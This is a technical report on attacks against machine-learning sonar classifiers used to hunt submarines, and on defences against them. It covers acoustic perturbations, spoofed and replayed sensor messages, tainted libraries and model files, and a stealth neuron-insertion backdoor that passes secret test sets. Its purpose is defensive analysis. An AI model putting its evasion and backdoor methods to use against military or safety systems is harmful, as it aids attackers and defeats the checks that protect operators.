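By June 2026, altering speech played through a loudspeaker could greatly increase a speech recogniser's errors. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a test of 100 altered spoken sentences, played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones indoors. The recogniser's word error rate (roughly, mistakes per hundred words) was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered sentences played the same way. The paper calls this an initial validation and leaves different distances, rooms and noise levels for later work.

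Two differences limit what this implies for submarines. First, the distances in air can be very short. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), for example, describes recordings made 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a soundproof studio. Second, the loudspeaker in the 2026 test played the speech and the alteration together as one sound. An interferer at sea has to add its sound to noise from another source, so the two can arrive with the wrong balance or timing.

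Shor, Baskin and Bronstein (2025) come closer to that arrangement in *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization*. They used a single loudspeaker, separate from the drone, to mislead a network that works out a drone's position in a room from the sound of its rotors. Because a sound added at one place also changes what microphones pick up elsewhere, they looked for a sound that would work wherever the drone was. They report a significant loss of accuracy, and placing the loudspeaker in the middle of the room worked nearly as well as computing the best place for it. This weakens the objection that an attacker must know exactly where everything is. But the attack was white-box, and the researchers calculated the echoes with a model of a room, and a room changes far less than the sea.

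Evidence from radio is mixed. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, 2020) found that classifiers that identify how a transmitter encodes its signal remained vulnerable to some attackers who knew only the statistics of the radio path, not its exact state. *Robustness Assessment of DL-Based Automatic Modulation Classification Model via Channel-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) extends such tests to physical radio channels. By contrast, a conference paper by Sinha and Soysal is titled *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*. Sound in water also travels about 200,000 times slower than radio, so an attacker's measurements of a path several kilometres long are seconds old before they can be used.

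No public study seems to have repeated the sonar attack by Bassett and colleagues with realistic ocean paths, or in a water tank, a lake or the sea. RAND cites an earlier review by Gilmer and colleagues, which found many of the threat models in this field unrealistic or contrived. The submarine simulation is open to the same criticism if read as a forecast, but Bassett and colleagues describe their experiments as a proof of concept. The experiments succeed as one, because they show that having to send the sound through a wave equation does not by itself protect a network.

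Tools for a harder test already exist. *UA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for models that recognise underwater sounds, combines artificial sources with BELLHOP, a program that traces sound through water with a chosen depth, seabed and temperature structure. Researchers can keep the source the same and change only the ocean, to test whether a sound computed for one set of conditions still works in another. *Heterogeneous 2D/1D Signal Representation Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Modulation Recognition* (2026) describes classifiers trained on simulated communication signals and tested on about 2,100 recordings from two trials in the South China Sea, in March and November 2025. Neither project includes an attacker, but an attack study could use the second project's approach to move from simulation to sea.

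## Falsified sensor data and stolen or altered models

A deceptive sound must remain effective after travelling through the sea to mislead a classifier. Attackers can avoid this constraint by inserting forged data after the sensor, or by altering or copying the model. These attacks resemble ordinary computer intrusion and need little of the mathematics behind adversarial perturbations. Smith and Ingram (2025) argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical attacks, as long as the attacker can get into the system. That is hard to do with a navy's closed systems, although sensors that report by radio or sound give an outsider a possible entry point.

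### False, repeated and late messages

Sonobuoys report by radio, but sensors on the seabed or on underwater drones often have to use acoustic modems, which send data through the water as sound. *Underwater and Air-Water Wireless Communication* (Aman, Al-Kuwari and colleagues, 2022) surveys attacks on both underwater networks and links between water and air. The table gives its definitions of the attacks that could forge, move or suppress a submarine contact, and the last column applies them to ASW.

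| Attack | What the attacker does | Possible effect on submarine detection |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Sends messages under a real sensor's identity | A contact appears where there is no submarine |
| Replay | Records genuine messages and sends them again | An old contact reappears, or old sea noise hides a new one |
| Sybil attack | Uses one device to claim many identities | A false contact seems to have independent confirmation |
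| Time-synchronisation attack | Convinces sensors that their neighbours' clocks show a different time | Contacts appear in the wrong place |
| Wormhole | Carries messages to a distant part of the network and repeats them there | Distant sensors seem close, and messages take the wrong route |
| Blackhole | Offers to forward messages, then drops them | Reports of a real submarine never arrive |

An attacker can hide a submarine by replaying a recording of empty sea over the link. This can work as well as replacing the spectrogram and also requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker has to block or overpower the real transmission too. If seven buoys pick up a passing tanker while the eighth's signal contains only the sound of quiet water, the crew has a reason to investigate.

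How much an attacker has to forge depends on where the classifier runs. If an aircraft receives raw sound, a false contact must sound like a submarine. If the sensor runs the classifier and transmits only the result, the attacker only has to forge a short message. Low bandwidth gives designers a reason to run the classifier on the sensor. Uncompressed sound at 8,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample needs 128 kilobits a second, while Aman and colleagues give 50 kilobits a second as the upper end for an acoustic link over half a kilometre. According to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, the Ocean of Things programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA has deployed thousands of floats that classify vessel signatures on board, which also saves power.

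Aman and colleagues list dozens of studies on the security of acoustic networks, including jamming experiments in a Connecticut lake, but only a handful on links between water and air. Sonobuoys operate at that boundary, so public research is thinnest for the sensors that ASW aircraft rely on, although navies may have done their own. Many traditional sonobuoys also transmit an analogue signal, which cannot carry a cryptographic proof of who sent it.

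### Why authentication is harder under water

A sender can prove its identity by attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. This takes more time and energy under water than on land. Aman and colleagues give acoustic data rates of 0.6 to 3 kilobits a second for distances of 28 to 120 kilometres. At the lowest rate, a 100-bit contact report takes 0.17 seconds to send. A common type of 512-bit digital signature adds 0.85 seconds and makes the message about six times as long.

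Acoustic modems draw 10 to 100 watts when they transmit, and compact sensors typically carry batteries of 10 to 100 watt-hours, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*. At 50 watts, a 10 watt-hour battery can power 12 minutes of transmission, enough for about 4,300 unsigned reports or 700 signed ones if the sensor does nothing else. Replacing the battery may require a research vessel that costs $20,000 to $50,000 a day.

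A shorter code would reduce this delay. If the sender and receiver share a secret key, they can use a 32-bit code, which adds only 0.05 seconds. On a fast network, 32 bits would be too few, because an attacker could try billions of guesses. At 600 bits a second, however, an attacker could send only about 4.5 forged reports a second and would wait about 30 years, on average, for one to be accepted. Because the slow link also limits the attacker, low bandwidth alone is a weak reason to leave messages unprotected.

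Managing the keys may be harder. Anyone who recovers a sensor might extract its key, and if all the sensors share that key, the attacker could then impersonate any of them. Giving each sensor its own key limits the damage, but a navy then has to load and track thousands of keys, and replacing one remotely uses scarce bandwidth.

A valid code does not show that a message is new. A receiver can test this by sending a random number and asking for it back, but over 10 kilometres the exchange takes more than 13 seconds, a wait that timestamps avoid. *Replay-Attack Countermeasures for Underwater Acoustic Networks* (Campagnaro, Tronchin and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of four replay attacks against two defences. One defence checks when the sender created the message, and the other uses a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of that time and the sender's address. The defences almost neutralised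 the attacks in two network layouts. In general, a hash prevents forgery only if its calculation includes a secret, because otherwise an attacker can compute a new one.

Timestamps also do not rule out delayed messages. A message from 10 kilometres away is at least 6.7 seconds old when it arrives, and older if other sensors relay it, so the receiver has to allow for these delays. An attacker who holds a message back for one second may stay within the age the receiver accepts.

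Some researchers try to recognise a sender by the way its signal travels through the water. *Authentication by Location Tracking in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2024) explains that this adds very little overhead, because receivers already measure the features it needs. An earlier method from the same group estimates the sender's position and velocity from the delays of the signal's echoes, predicts the next measurement, and judges whether the sender is genuine by how much the actual measurement differs from the prediction. Movement makes this harder because the echoes keep changing. The method would not expose a captured sensor that sends false reports from its usual place.

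### From a wrong clock to a wrong track

When a system calculates distance from the time a sound takes to arrive, an error in time becomes an error in distance:

Δd = c · Δt

At a sound speed c of 1,500 metres a second, a 10-millisecond timing error shifts the estimate by 15 metres and a one-second error by 1,500 metres. If a report states when the sensor detected the submarine, and the receiver uses that time, delaying the report makes the contact out of date but doesn't change its stated position. To change the position, the attacker has to alter the recorded time, the sensor's clock or a signal whose arrival time is itself the measurement.

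Passive bearings also depend on timing, and a small clock error can produce a much larger error in position. Suppose two hydrophones are 1,000 metres apart and a submarine is 10 kilometres away, perpendicular to the line between them. A 10-millisecond clock error changes the apparent difference in path length by 15 metres, which turns the bearing by about 15/1,000 radians, or 0.86 degrees. At 10 kilometres, that shifts the submarine's apparent position sideways by 150 metres. A one-second error would imply a path difference of 1,500 metres, which software could reject automatically because the difference cannot exceed the 1,000 metres between the sensors.

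False positions cause similar errors. Wright lists false GPS signals as a threat to ships, and a sonobuoy that gets its position from GPS could be vulnerable too. If a false signal shifts one buoy's recorded position by 500 metres at right angles to its bearing line, the line also shifts by 500 metres. The submarine's estimated position is the point where this line crosses another buoy's line. That point moves by 500 metres if the lines cross at 90 degrees, and by 500/sin 30°, or 1,000 metres, if they cross at 30 degrees.

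A tracker can limit the damage from a single bad report. In its simplest form, it combines each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

With K = 0.2, a report that is wrong by 1,500 metres moves the track by 300 metres. A tracker that accepted only measurements within, for example, 300 metres of the prediction would ignore the report.

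A slow attack can get past that limit. Suppose the submarine is stationary, the measurements contain no noise, and the attacker increases the error by 15 metres with each report. The gap between measurement and prediction levels off at 15/0.2 = 75 metres, well within the limit. After 100 reports, the track is about 1,440 metres from the submarine. The classifier has worked correctly throughout, but a helicopter sent to the tracked position would search in the wrong place.

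A steadily growing clock error also creates false motion. If the error grows by one millisecond every second, a stationary object appears to move at 1.5 metres a second, or about three knots. That could make a wreck with noisy equipment nearby look like a slow submarine, or change the apparent speed of a real one.

### One transmitter posing as many sensors

Crews trust a contact more when several sensors report it. If each of three sensors has a 1% chance of a false report and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about once in a million cases. The errors are not independent if one attacker controls all three sensor identities, because the attacker can make them report the same false contact. Taking the median of the reported positions helps only while genuine sensors outnumber false ones.

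A Sybil attack would be difficult against a small field of sonobuoys, because a crew that has dropped eight buoys knows how many signals to expect and roughly where they should come from. The attack is more plausible against thousands of drifting floats, where individual devices regularly fail, move or stop transmitting. Aman and colleagues list a 2013 defence that checks for unusual rates of sending and discarding messages, but an attacker might evade it by limiting each false identity's activity.

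### Software around the model

Altered software can affect every aircraft that receives the update, whereas false messages affect only the sensors whose data the attacker can reach. Wright thinks attacks on ship sensors are most likely to come from insiders who introduce malicious code through software and firmware updates. He gives no figures to support this, but he describes several ways attackers could get in, including USB devices, satellite links and trusted users whose own computers have been compromised.

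The code may stay dormant until a certain date or until the ship reaches a certain position. Wright adds that a sound in the water could activate it through the sonar. It would work much like a backdoor in a classifier, except that the condition for activating it would be in ordinary software, where engineers are more likely to find it.

Wright also warns that built-in tests often miss a sensor that has lost performance without failing. A sonar could power up, produce a picture and pass its checks while malicious code removed some faint sounds. He compares this with Stuxnet, a computer virus that made the readings from uranium centrifuges look normal while the machines spun fast enough to tear themselves apart. Stuxnet shows that an intruder can falsify what operators see, but it attacked industrial equipment and did not involve a trained model.

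#### Libraries and pretrained models

Machine-learning engineers build on software and models from outside their organisations. Smith and Ingram report that in late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of the test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A standard installation tool installed the attackers' public package instead of the genuine one, and the package collected usernames, network addresses and files and sent them to the attackers. The known damage was data theft, but malicious code on a training computer could also alter the model.

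Model files can also carry malicious code. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The files used a format that can run code when someone opens them. Smith and Ingram say such models were still appearing there in early 2025, despite protections against them. Some up-to-date software also remained vulnerable because it accepted older model files.

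None of these cases involved sonar, but sonar researchers do use pretrained models. Bassett and colleagues built their simulated submarine detectors from three networks trained on photographs. If a navy did the same, keeping its computers off the internet would not protect them from a bad model that staff had carried in. Isolation would make it harder for malicious code to send data out, but the code could still change a classifier.

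#### Compression and updates

Engineers often compress a model before deployment by storing its parameters less precisely. Using one byte for each parameter instead of four makes the file a quarter of the size and easier to send by radio. Smith and Ingram describe research in which a model works normally at full precision but behaves maliciously once its parameters are rounded. A navy would therefore need to test the compressed model it installs, since tests of the original could miss the problem.

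SensorMAX's encrypted link would not help if an intruder had already altered the model on the computer that prepares the update, though no public source reports that this has happened. Signed updates and records of a model's origin reduce this risk, but they depend on the security of the computers that create them.

### An altered network that passes its tests

Running an altered model on a secret set of test recordings may not reveal the alteration. *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020) described an attacker who can edit a network without seeing the test set. *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) then proved that, under certain conditions, such an attacker can very probably change the network's answer to one chosen input without changing its answers on the test set.

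A neural network turns an input u into a list of n numbers, Φ(u), and its final layers F use that list to choose an answer. The attacker replaces F with an altered version, Fₐ. The attack succeeds if

|Fₐ(Φ(u)) − F(Φ(u))| ≤ ε for every u in the secret test set

|Fₐ(Φ(u′)) − F(Φ(u′))| ≥ Δ for the trigger u′

The attacker must change the model's output by at least Δ on the trigger but by no more than ε on the test set. Adding one neuron can do this. The neuron outputs zero unless a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and the attacker sets the weights so that the trigger pushes the sum above it. If no test example does, ε is zero and the test results don't change.

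The attack works because of the geometry of long lists of numbers. When n is large, two directions chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular. The attacker chooses a random direction for the trigger, and the added neuron responds only to inputs that lie far enough in that direction. Few test examples are likely to do so. If q is an upper limit on the chance that any one of them does, and the test set has M examples, then

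probability of success ≥ 1 − M · q

The formula of Tyukin and colleagues gives a q of about eight in a million for n = 200 and the settings from one of their experiments. With 2,500 test examples, the attack would then succeed at least 98% of the time. The attacker would be guaranteed some chance of success under this formula unless the navy had more than 125,000 test recordings, and few navies could collect that many of submarines.

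The calculation assumes that the attacker can find a trigger that produces exactly the intended list of numbers. If the match is off by 1%, the guaranteed success rate is 95.6%. At 5% it falls to 10.5%, and at 10% this formula gives no guarantee. The attack could still succeed at 10%, since a second theorem, which makes further assumptions about how the test data are spread, gives 88.6% for that error.

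#### The experiments

Tyukin and colleagues tested the idea only on images. On handwritten digits, adding a neuron worked in 20 of 20 attempts, and replacing an existing neuron worked in 17 of 20. On small colour photographs, adding a neuron worked in 13 of 20. In the other seven attempts, at least one of the 1,000 test images activated the new neuron.

Replacing a neuron leaves the network's size and layout unchanged, so an engineer who checks only those would miss the change. The attack works because large networks often contain spare neurons. In one 128-neuron layer of the photograph network, the researchers could remove any one of 85 neurons without affecting performance on the test images.

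These results are more worrying in one respect than Dahme's poisoned classifier, which would fail a test containing only trucks. A successful alteration of the kind Tyukin and colleagues describe passes even a separate test on submarine recordings, provided the navy selected them without knowing the trigger. The alteration also needs no poisoned data or retraining.

#### The access it requires

The attacker must be able to edit the network's code or parameters. Tyukin and colleagues suggest this could be a disgruntled developer, a member of the IT staff, a company that trains models for others or someone who shares an altered model publicly. The attacker also needs an upper limit on the size of the test set and an estimate of how widely the set's representations inside the network are spread, but doesn't need to see the set.

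A submarine would find the trigger difficult to use. The researchers fed their trigger images directly to the network and did not test whether the attack survived noise added to the image. At sea, a submarine would have to make a sound that produced nearly the same internal values in the network as the trigger image, even after echoes, background noise and signal processing had changed the sound. The attacker could lower the neuron's threshold to tolerate more variation, but ordinary test recordings would then be more likely to activate it. An attacker who could also feed false data to the detector could reproduce the trigger more accurately, but could instead replay a recording of empty sea without using the trigger.

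Someone with permission to edit the model could also simply raise the score needed to report a submarine. This would hide the faintest submarines without any trigger, but a test with recordings of faint submarines would reveal the loss. An alteration that uses a trigger is therefore worth the extra effort mainly against a navy that tests its models well. It can escape tests of the model's answers, but not a check of the file's digital fingerprint, which changes if even one parameter is changed.

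### The 2018 contractor breach

An intruder with read-only access can still steal recordings and models. In January and February 2018, hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, which develops submarine technology and underwater weapons for the US Navy. The main account, The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, relies on unnamed American officials.

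The stolen files included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines and material on Sea Dragon, a secret project to fit an existing weapon to an existing Navy platform. The hackers also took signals and sensor data, information about cryptographic systems in submarine radio rooms, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit. The contractor kept all this on an unclassified network, although officials told the Post that the material would be classified when combined.

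Investigators blamed a Guangdong division of China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency. The Chinese embassy told Reuters that China opposes all forms of cyberattack, according to SecureWorld's *3 facts about Navy undersea warfare data hack* (2018). The US Navy declined to discuss details, DW reported. DW's account and Fortune's *Chinese Hackers Steal Sensitive Data on U.S. Subs and Missiles* (2018) both draw on the Post, so neither independently confirms what the hackers took or who they were.

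In October 2018, the Secretary of the Navy ordered a cybersecurity review after several serious losses of classified and sensitive information. Navy Times (2019) lists the contractor breach among those losses. *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) drew on 85 interviews and 31 site visits but did not investigate the individual incidents. It found that the Navy had not anticipated attacks through its contractors and that relying on companies to report their own breaches had "demonstrably failed", as CyberScoop reported.

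The Post does not mention a machine-learning model or training recordings, and none of these accounts links the theft to an attack on a model. "Signals and sensor data" could include sonar recordings, but the phrase is too vague to tell. The data could be valuable without machine learning. James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander, told the Post that the data could help China work out how far away the United States could detect Chinese submarines.

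### From stolen files to a better attack

After the classifier itself, stolen recordings are the most useful thing an attacker can have, because they can be used to train a substitute on the same sounds, sensors and labels. In the linear example of a transfer attack, the effect depended on how many of the substitute's weights agreed in sign with the real model's. An attack keeps 10% of its effect if a substitute trained on public ship noise agrees on 55% of the signs, and 60% if stolen recordings raise the agreement to 80%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how better training data could help an attacker who never obtains the model.

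An attacker with an exact copy of the model can calculate gradients directly and test as many inputs as they like without anyone noticing. The 1,000 queries that would take over an hour on a live detector would take ten seconds on a computer that ran the stolen classifier on 100 clips a second.

An attacker with a stolen copy of the model may still lack full white-box access. The attacker also needs to know how the system produces its spectrograms, what score triggers a report and how the tracker combines successive reports. Some of these settings may be in other files.

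The most practical use of a stolen model may be to rehearse avoiding detection. A navy could run recordings of its own submarine through the copy to learn which speeds or machinery settings the classifier tends to miss. The crew could then use those speeds or settings on patrol, without playing any computed sound or touching the hunter's equipment. The navy would have to estimate how its submarine sounds through the hunter's sensors, which stolen sensor data would help it do.

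A stolen model could also reveal something about its training data. Smith and Ingram describe attacks that reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. A similar attack might show a navy which parts of its submarine's signature a rival already knows, though a method that works on faces may not recover anything useful from a sonar classifier.

Anyone who recovers a float that classifies ships on board may be able to steal its model by copying it. Running the classifier only at a protected site would reduce this risk, but every sensor would then have to send more data over a slow link.

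Retraining makes a stolen model less useful over time. If a system retrains in minutes, a copy stolen in the morning may differ from the model in use that afternoon, although small updates may leave most of the model's weaknesses in place. Stolen recordings probably stay useful for longer, because a submarine can keep the same propeller and much of its machinery for years, and the navy that lost the recordings will probably have to keep training its classifiers on them.

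## Protecting training data, models and updates

A recording passes through several steps before it changes what a crew sees on the screen. A sonobuoy picks up the sound, an analyst labels it, engineers turn it into spectrograms and train a model on them, and an aircraft loads the model. A navy can put a control at each step. Controls that protect the files are cheap and well understood. It is much harder to tell whether the sound in a file is genuine and its label correct, and researchers have tested most of the methods for doing so on photographs.

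The most direct government guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA), two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include defence contractors and the owners of US national security systems, but its advice is not binding. The NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues (2025), which also classifies the attacks, reviews the technical defences and their failures. Neither document covers sonar. The table applies their advice, along with some common security practices, to the submarine-detection pipeline.

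| Control | What it stops or exposes | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Record of origin | Data from unknown sources | False data from a known source |
| Hash | Changes to a file after someone has fingerprinted it | Errors already in the file |
| Digital signature | Files from an outsider posing as a trusted sender | An insider or an infected computer with a valid key |
| Restricted access | Changes by people with no reason to touch the data | Abuse by people who need access for their work |
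| Independent second labelling | Labels that one analyst flipped or got wrong | Altered sound with a correct label |
| Quarantine of new data | Poison that would enter training before anyone looked | Poison that passes the checks |
| Approval before release | Models that have lost accuracy on a known class | A backdoor whose trigger is absent from the tests |
| Return to an earlier model | Further use of a bad update | Poison already in the earlier model |

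### A record of every change

The NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger of the training data, in which nobody can erase an old entry. If an engineer crops a recording, they add the cropped version as a new entry, describe the change and sign it. The training software checks the database's certificate before each run. If the check fails, the software stops and staff audit the whole database. For a sonar recording, the ledger could list the buoy, the time and position, each processing step, the analyst's name and the evidence for the label.

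Dahme proposes a compact way to protect such a collection with hashes, the digital fingerprints of files. For each recording, the software computes

leaf = hash(identifier, label, hash of the sound file, hash of the spectrogram file)

It then hashes the leaves in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, is left. Changing one label changes its leaf and every value above it, including the root. With 10,000 recordings, checking that one of them belongs to the collection takes about 14 hashes. An engineer signs the root, and the training software will not run if the data no longer match the signed root.

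This would have stopped an intruder who flipped Dahme's 48 truck labels after the signing. But Dahme also lists a compromised labelling company among his possible attackers, and that company would flip the labels before signing its own work, so the signatures would be valid. His conclusion that only cryptographic controls are reliable goes too far, because a signature proves who sent a file but not that the data are sound. Signatures do help afterwards, because investigators can use them to find everything else the company supplied.

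Labels from ships' radio broadcasts have the same weakness. The ledger can show which broadcast a label came from and when, and the hashes can show that nobody has changed it since, but if the ship broadcast a false type, these controls preserve the false label.

Dahme and the NSA both recommend digital signatures that a future quantum computer could not forge. This makes sense for submarine recordings, which may stay in use for decades. One such standard, ML-DSA-65, produces signatures of about 3.3 kilobytes, which add little to a model file of nearly a megabyte.

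Signing the model protects it from undetected changes between the computer that builds it and the aircraft. The signature check would expose a hidden neuron added after signing, which NIST's taxonomy would class as model poisoning. Engineers should sign the compressed model they install, since compression can change its behaviour. For models from outside, Smith and Ingram advise checking signatures, looking for malicious code and trying the model on an isolated computer first.

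None of this helps if an intruder controls the computer that trains and signs the model. A second team could train a model from the same signed data and compare the two, but training involves random choices, so the models can differ even if neither was tampered with. NIST says this randomness is an obstacle to verification and calls protection against supply-chain model poisoning a critical open problem.

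### A second opinion on the label

Restricting access reduces the number of people who can flip a label. For instance, a contractor who cuts up recordings does not need to edit the labels. The labelling staff do, so the navy has to check their work.

Suppose someone has falsely labelled 20 of a navy's 200 submarine recordings as "background". A second analyst, who cannot see the first labels, recognises a submarine 90% of the time. This analyst will dispute about 18 of the 20 false labels and about 18 of the 180 correct ones, so a third person has to settle about 36 cases. About two false labels will go undetected. If the 20 recordings are of a very quiet submarine that the analyst recognises only half the time, about ten will go undetected.

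Having a second analyst label recordings works worst where a few false labels do the most damage. It also fails against a submarine that deliberately changes its sound while being recorded, because both analysts will correctly label it a submarine. A navy could not label thousands of hours of merchant traffic twice, but it could do this for every submarine recording and for background recordings that the model scores as similar to a submarine.

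New recordings can stay quarantined outside the training set while this goes on. Documented poisoning attacks show why this delay matters. Attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files. NIST points out that these attackers counted on the models being continuously updated. Software that detects attacks on industrial plants is a closer parallel to sonar, and engineers often retrain it on data from the plant's own sensors. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining can teach the software to ignore a later attack.

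### Screening for poison

In January 2022, according to CSET, Neal Ziring of the NSA said that research on detecting attacks was far less mature than research on carrying them out. Research on backdoor defences is now plentiful but uneven in quality. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers and found that over 73% of the defences had been tried on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images. The papers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. When Abad and colleagues ran over 3,000 experiments, the defences' performance varied substantially with the setup and dropped on harder images.

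#### Outliers inside the model

Poisoned examples with the same trigger often shift a network's internal values in the same direction, even when they look ordinary. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use this to find them. They first train a model on the suspect data. For each suspect example with internal values h, they then find the mixture of trusted examples from the same class that comes closest to it, and subtract the mixture:

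r = h − (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₘhₘ)

Here h₁ to hₘ are the internal values of the trusted examples, and the weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. The remainder r is the part that the weighted average of the trusted examples does not reproduce. Poisoned examples tend to have remainders that point the same way, while the remainder of an unusual but genuine example points in its own direction. The method looks for a class whose remainders share an unusually strong common direction and flags the examples that lie far along it.

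In tests with 12 attacks on three collections of images, the method found over 99.5% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. After Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time. When they ignored the common direction and flagged examples only by the size of the remainder, they found just 70%, 16% and 25% of the poisoned examples in the three collections.

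They also ran eight earlier detectors. On every dataset, each detector missed more than a fifth of the poisoned data in at least one attack. One detector found every poisoned image in one attack on CIFAR-10 and none in another, although both attacks poisoned 1% of the data. A navy that chose a detector because of one good result could therefore get no protection against a different trigger.

The new method might suit sonar in some ways. In one test, it found all 50 poisoned images in a class of 500, which is close to the number of submarine recordings a navy might hold. However, it needs about 30 trusted examples per class to work well, and a navy may not have 30 recordings of a new submarine, let alone 30 it can trust. It also assumes that the attacker has only one target class and finds that class by comparing it with the others, which is harder when a detector has only three classes.

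Even a low rate of false flags can remove much of one class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images, and the method wrongly flagged 1.96% of all clean images, or roughly 960. If they all came from the attacked class, that class lost nearly a fifth of its clean images. A navy could tolerate this loss when an attacker wants submarines to pass as background, because the suspect class is then "background" and recordings of empty sea are easy to replace. If the attacker wants false alarms, the suspect class is "submarine", and the navy would be discarding its scarcest recordings.

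#### The effect of a single example

Another approach, which NIST describes as Region of Non-Interest, excludes an example if adding it to the training data lowers the model's accuracy. This can catch a mislabelled recording that makes the model worse at recognising similar sounds. It would probably miss a backdoor, because a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. It might also reject a genuine recording of an unfamiliar submarine, since that recording could lower the model's confidence on similar ones.

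The method is also slow, because each check needs another training run. At five minutes a run, checking 10,000 recordings one by one would take about 35 days on one computer, and checking 50 new ones would take just over four hours. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating which training examples contributed most to a particular answer. After a crew reports a suspicious miss, engineers can use them to look for the recordings that led the model to classify that sound as background.

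#### Limits on each contributor

A navy can also limit the harm without identifying the poisoned recordings. In Deep Partition Aggregation, engineers divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and classify each sound by majority vote. A poisoned recording sits in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If 11 models vote nine to two that a sound is a submarine, an attacker must change four votes to hide it, because changing three still leaves a six-to-five majority. If engineers put everything from one contractor into the same part, that contractor can change only one vote, however many recordings it supplies.

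The guarantee holds, but it leaves each model with little training data. Dividing 200 submarine recordings among 11 models gives each about 18, and models trained on so few may not reach a nine-to-two vote on a quiet submarine. A simpler rule caps the number of clips from any one vessel, contractor or mission, which would prevent a single ship from dominating a small class. The cap can be impossible to apply when all recordings of a submarine come from one encounter.

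Defences against poisoned training data can fail when an attacker exploits the source of the labels. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes such an attack on malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus software. The poisoned files were valid programs and resembled normal training data. Removing the most suspicious 5% of each class gave only limited protection, as did voting among models trained on five parts of the data. Sonar collections labelled from ships' broadcasts also rely on an outside source for their labels, so this failure is more relevant to them than the defences' good results on images with visible patches.

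#### Why no screen can be complete

A submarine's propeller tone and an attacker's trigger tone can look the same to a screening program because both appear in many recordings with the same label, which is the kind of pattern the model is supposed to learn. NIST cites research showing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without extra assumptions about the attack. It also cites an impossibility result for attacks on a subgroup of examples, such as one quiet type of submarine within a larger class.

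Knowledge of sonar could supply some of the missing assumptions. An analyst would have good reason to suspect a 37-hertz tone if the same tone appeared in recordings of a tanker, a tug and empty sea, all labelled "background". Software could search for such tones, but nobody appears to have published a test of this on ship noise.

Work on speech offers only partial help. The detector by Mohammadi and colleagues looks for unusual high-frequency energy and cut their attack's success rate from 95% to between 5% and 15%, but it would do little against the low tones a sonar trigger needs. *SpeechGuard* (2026) reports a gap in backdoor defences for speech recognition. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) tries to repair a poisoned model with clean data equal to 5% of the training set. For a training set of 10,000 sonar recordings, the navy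 would need 500 that it was sure were clean. The paper reports finding only one earlier audio method of this kind for comparison.

The NSA suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. This should help against flipped labels, but probably not against a backdoor.

### What 300 clean tests can prove

Before release, someone other than the engineer who trained the model should test it and sign the approval. Suppose the model makes no errors on 300 independent test recordings. If its true error rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

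(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

Even after a flawless test, the error rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. A crew receiving five-second clips from eight sonobuoys gets 5,760 clips an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 58 false reports an hour before the tracker filtered them. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the navy would need a perfect result on about 3,000 recordings.

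The 300 recordings also have to be independent. If engineers cut them from ten long recordings of ten vessels, the model will tend to get clips from the same vessel all right or all wrong. In the worst case, the 300 clips count as only ten tests, and the same formula gives a limit of 26%. Even with independent recordings, if only 20 of the 300 are submarines, a perfect score is still consistent with the model missing up to 14% of submarines.

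All these figures apply only to sounds like those in the test. If no test recording contains the trigger, the test cannot show whether the model has a backdoor, even with 300,000 recordings. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), which used simple images, backdoors worked between 97% and 100% of the time, while the models' accuracy on clean images often stayed near normal. On one collection, the largest loss in accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, when a fifth of the data was poisoned.

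Testing still catches cruder attacks, including flipped labels if engineers check each class separately. A navy can also run the old and new models on the same recordings and review every classification that changed. If the new model classifies a known submarine as background when the old one did not, the navy should find out why before releasing it.

Engineers can inspect a model for signs of a backdoor. Some tools try to reconstruct the trigger, but they generally assume a fixed pattern, and the sea distorts a sound differently each time. Other tools train a second model to recognise poisoned ones, which according to NIST requires thousands of example models. This is a serious obstacle for large networks but may not be for small sonar classifiers. Training 2,000 classifiers at five minutes each would take one computer about a week, and a navy could spare that time ashore when preparing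 a main release.

### Going back to an earlier model

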